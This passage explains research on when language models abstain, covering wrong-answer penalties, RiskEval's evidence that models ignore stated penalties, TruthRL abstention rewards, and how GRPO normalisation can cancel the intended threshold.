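o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts it behind the other model. With a penalty of 1 or more, both models score below 0, the score of a system that abstains on every question.

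The comparison doesn't establish that the newer model is better at choosing when to abstain. If o4-mini withheld half of its answers at random, its score at a penalty of 1 would still rise from −51 to about −25. For this reason, the evaluation in *I-CALM* (2026) has a second stage in which a model that abstained must give its best guess. The researchers can then count how many correct answers it withheld.

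### Objections to the scoring argument

Kalai and colleagues concede that scoring answers in three categories is crude, since errors differ in seriousness and a model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. They accept stated thresholds that may be arbitrary because they consider it impractical to base penalties on the real harm of each error.

Grading mistakes also shift the threshold. Suppose the grader marks a share m of wrong answers as right. Answering then pays when p + (1 − p)m is above t, or

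p > (t − m)/(1 − m).

With t = 0.75 and m = 0.1, the real threshold is 0.72. At t = 0.1, guessing would always pay.

A more basic difficulty is that the proof assumes the test-taker maximises its expected score. Whether language models do this is an empirical question, as is whether developers would train them to if the benchmarks changed.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) presented RiskEval, a test that penalises wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, with λ stated in the prompt and set between 0 and 100. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for 10 and 0.99 for 100. Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave the test to ten models, without training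 them for it, using school mathematics, graduate-level science questions and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

The models answered almost every question and stated about the same confidence whatever the penalty was. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then overrode the models' decisions by withholding any answer for which the model's stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). The table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are scaled for the size of the penalty, and abstaining on every question would score 0.

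| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, rule applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The outside rule helped all ten models, so their stated confidence contained information that they did not use when deciding whether to answer. But no model scored above 0, because the stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 84 points, which implies that it was right about 7% of the time. The results on this exam suggest that higher stated confidence tends to go with better answers, a weaker claim than Wang and colleagues' statement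 that models often know their own uncertainty.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) is more favourable to the models. It fits the chance of abstaining as a function of the model's confidence and the question's difficulty, and estimates the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. According to Moon's summary, large models abstained more as the threshold in their instructions rose, but didn't follow it closely. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%.

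The wording of the prompt may explain part of the disagreement. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions. Half of the prompts had an extra instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
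| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at every threshold, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention or slightly reduced it. Someone who measured only how often the models abstained could have mistaken the effect of the wording for obedience to the rule. Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and their rates also changed by at most 3.4 points as the threshold rose.

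Moon also tested whether the models lacked only an estimate of their own accuracy. The prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was right, and the model had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04.

Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, calibrated the probability of "true" on labelled questions, and gave the answer only if the calibrated probability was above t. As t rose from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9, coverage fell from 46% to 17% to 4%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from 71% to 82% to 89%. But the labels came from the same questions as the test. When the system was calibrated on TriviaQA and tested at t = 0.75 on PopQA, another factual set, it answered 29% of the questions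 and scored worse than always abstaining.

### Rewards as abstention costs

Developers can also build the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward r for abstaining. Answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it pays when

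p > (1 + r)/2.

On Chow's scale the abstention cost is c = (1 − r)/2.

| Reward r for abstaining | Cost c | Answer if p is above | Equivalent penalty in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A developer should therefore be able to set coverage by choosing r. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three models with TruthRL, separately for each reward and each of three sets of factual questions. The table gives the trained models' coverage.

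| Model | Questions | r = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = −0.5 | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 47.0% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 23.2% | 19.7% | 19.5% | 3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.9% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions | 46.4% | 50.5% | 50.1% | 4.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 19.0% | 20.1% | 20.3% | 1.3 points |
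| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 76.7% | 78.1% | 79.1% | 2.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 75.5% | 77.5% | 74.2% | 3.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PopQA | 45.5% | 43.4% | 38.2% | 7.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 92.4% | 90.1% | 91.7% | 2.3 points |

Coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the model answered most often when abstaining earned the most, the reverse of what the incentive should produce.

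Small differences can be consistent with the theory. Moving r from 0.5 to −0.5 should change the decision to answer or abstain only for questions that the model has between a 25% and a 75% chance of getting right. If a model is nearly certain to be right on 60% of questions and nearly certain to be wrong on 35%, coverage can shift by at most 5 percentage points.

On Natural Questions, however, many questions seem to fall in between. Zhang and colleagues also used their probe, the small classifier, to rank the answers of a Qwen2.5-7B model trained for accuracy alone. Selective risk was 23.8% at 14.7% coverage, 31.1% at 32.5% and 36.9% at 47.0%. The answers added between 14.7% and 32.5% coverage were therefore right 63% of the time, and those added between 32.5% and 47.0% were right 50% of the time. Together they make up 32% of the questions. A model that used the same information as the probe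 should answer most of these questions at r = −0.5 and abstain on most of them at r = 0.5, but TruthRL's coverage differed by only 4.7 points between the two settings.

### How training can lose the threshold

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse why a model trained this way may not learn the threshold. They describe the decision as a gate. The model answers with probability s, which depends on an internal number v through s = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and abstaining earns 0, so answering a question with probability p of success earns m = (1 + λ)p − λ on average. Training changes v in proportion to

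s(1 − s)·[m − β(v − v₀)].

The second term in the brackets comes from the anchor, a common penalty for moving away from the original model. v₀ is the original value of v, and β sets the anchor's strength.

The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half of the time and 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so the reward for answering again and the pull back to the original model both become about 250 times weaker. The anchor therefore does little to prevent this collapse, although developers might expect it to.

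This can do lasting harm because a network shares its parameters across questions. If every question had its own v, v would eventually settle at v₀ + m/β, which is high for questions worth answering and low for the others. Suppose λ is 3 and the model has a 95% chance of being correct on 40% of questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering earns 0.8 on the first group and −2.2 on the second, an average of −1.0. The quickest way to gain reward is to lower v for all questions at once, including the ones the model can answer. The average reward then rises from −1.0 towards 0, which looks like progress on the training curve, although a model that answered only the first group would average 0.32.

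Che and colleagues prove that such a collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited internal signal for deciding whether to answer, and the model must choose during training whether to abstain. Within ten training steps, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained only once, later began to answer again. Their proofs cover simplified models, and they acknowledge that an ordinary language model doesn't meet all the assumptions.

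This collapse alone doesn't explain the table, because TruthRL's models didn't stop answering. Another result from Che and colleagues may explain it better. Many developers, including Zhang and colleagues, use GRPO, which samples several replies to each question, subtracts the average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a group of G replies contains one answer and G − 1 abstentions, the answer's adjusted reward is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. The penalty λ cancels out, so the learned threshold is 0.5 whatever threshold the developer intended.

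r cancels out in the same way in any group with only two kinds of reply. Zhang and colleagues sampled five replies per question. If four are wrong and one abstains, the abstention's adjusted reward is 2 and each wrong answer's is −0.5, whether r is −0.9 or 0.5. r matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. At r = −1, abstaining and answering wrongly earn the same reward, so the rewards in such a group don't favor abstaining over a wrong answer.

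A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B is consistent with this explanation. Coverage stayed near 100% at r = −1 and fell abruptly at r = −0.9. Raising r further to 0 changed coverage little and did not always lower it. Without the division by the standard deviation, a change of 0.1 in the reward would be a weak signal. They didn't repeat the experiment without the division, so the explanation is likely but untested.

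Che and colleagues propose that the model should always answer and also report a confidence q. Training rewards right answers and scores the reported confidence as 1 − (y − q)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the true probability that the answer is right, the slope of the expected score with respect to q is 2(p − q), so training pushes q towards p. This slope has no factor that vanishes at low confidence. The operator applies the abstention threshold afterwards. In their experiments, this method improved coverage, accuracy and calibration.

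### Training a model to read the threshold

Another approach puts the threshold in the prompt during training, so that one model can handle different penalties for wrong answers. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way using four versions of reinforcement learning, each with three random seeds. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and abstaining earned 0, which is the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues multiplied by 1 − t. The versions differed in how many replies they compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the reward used the stated threshold. None of these changes gave a consistent gain, but each run used only 504 questions.

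Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on examples that gave an answer only when a calibrated estimate of the model's accuracy was above the stated threshold, which was 0.5 or 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Another version, trained on four thresholds, answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, so it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. But when Moon added a line asking for a reply of a few words, this version answered 93% at 0.75.

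### Better answers or better abstention?

Training a model to abstain could still be worthwhile if it made better decisions than a separate selector. Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting selective risk into two parts. Let r₀ be the original model's error rate when it answers everything. At coverage φ,

selective risk = r₀/φ − A − D·(1 − φ)/φ.

The answering ability A is the number of the original model's errors that the new system corrects, minus the number of right answers it changes to wrong ones, all divided by the number of questions it answers. The distinguishing ability D is the share of questions the new system declines to answer that the original model got wrong.

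For example, Qwen2.5-7B got about 39.8% of TriviaQA questions wrong before training. TruthRL, at r = 0, answered 72.7% of the questions, with A = 6.1% and D = 86.2%. The formula gives an error rate on answered questions of 54.7 − 6.1 − 32.4 = 16.2%. When a threshold on semantic entropy withheld the same share of the original model's answers, A was 0, because the answers didn't change, and D was 86.8%, for an error rate of 54.7 − 32.6 = 22.1%. All of TruthRL's 5.9-point advantage came from better answers.

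Of the questions that TruthRL withheld, the original model had got 84.3% wrong on average across the nine settings, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. TruthRL's average gain from better answers was 5.1 points. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that special losses for image classifiers improved the classifier rather than the selector. The measure D slightly favors TruthRL because it counts withholding a question as a good decision if the original model got it wrong, even when the trained model could now answer it.

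If the advantage comes from accuracy, developers could train for accuracy alone and leave abstention to a separate selector. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained this way, with the probe as selector, against three methods that train a model to abstain. For each comparison, they set the probe's threshold so that both systems answered the same number of questions.

| Method that trains the model to abstain | Selective risk, that method | Selective risk, accuracy training plus probe |
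|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (fine-tuning on "sure" and "unsure" labels) | 29.0% | 20.9% |
| UCPO (reinforcement learning, adjustable abstention reward) | 32.0% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, r = 0.5 | 28.1% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, r = 0 | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, r = −0.5 | 27.3% | 25.9% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than even a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy, which requires no further training. TruthRL came closer, but its selective risk was still 1.5 points higher on average over the three rewards, and it did worse in 17 of 27 comparisons.

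The 27 comparisons are not fully independent, because TruthRL's three versions had nearly the same coverage in each setting. The result also depends on one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. On that model, accuracy training plus the probe had lower risk than TruthRL in all nine comparisons, by 5.1 points on average. On the other two models it had lower risk in 8 of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher. The overall average therefore supports the claim that the separate selector is competitive with TruthRL, but not that it is generally better.

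An operator can also add a probe to a TruthRL model, but the probe can only withhold more answers, because the model gives none for questions it declines. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, the combination was sometimes better than their own method at low coverage and worse near TruthRL's own coverage.

The study, a preprint, covers three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of short factual questions. Results may differ for larger models or for tasks such as mathematics and long documents. The grader agreed with human judgement on 273 of 300 sampled replies. It marked 25 right answers as wrong or as abstentions and accepted one reply it should have rejected, so the measured risks are probably somewhat too high for all methods.
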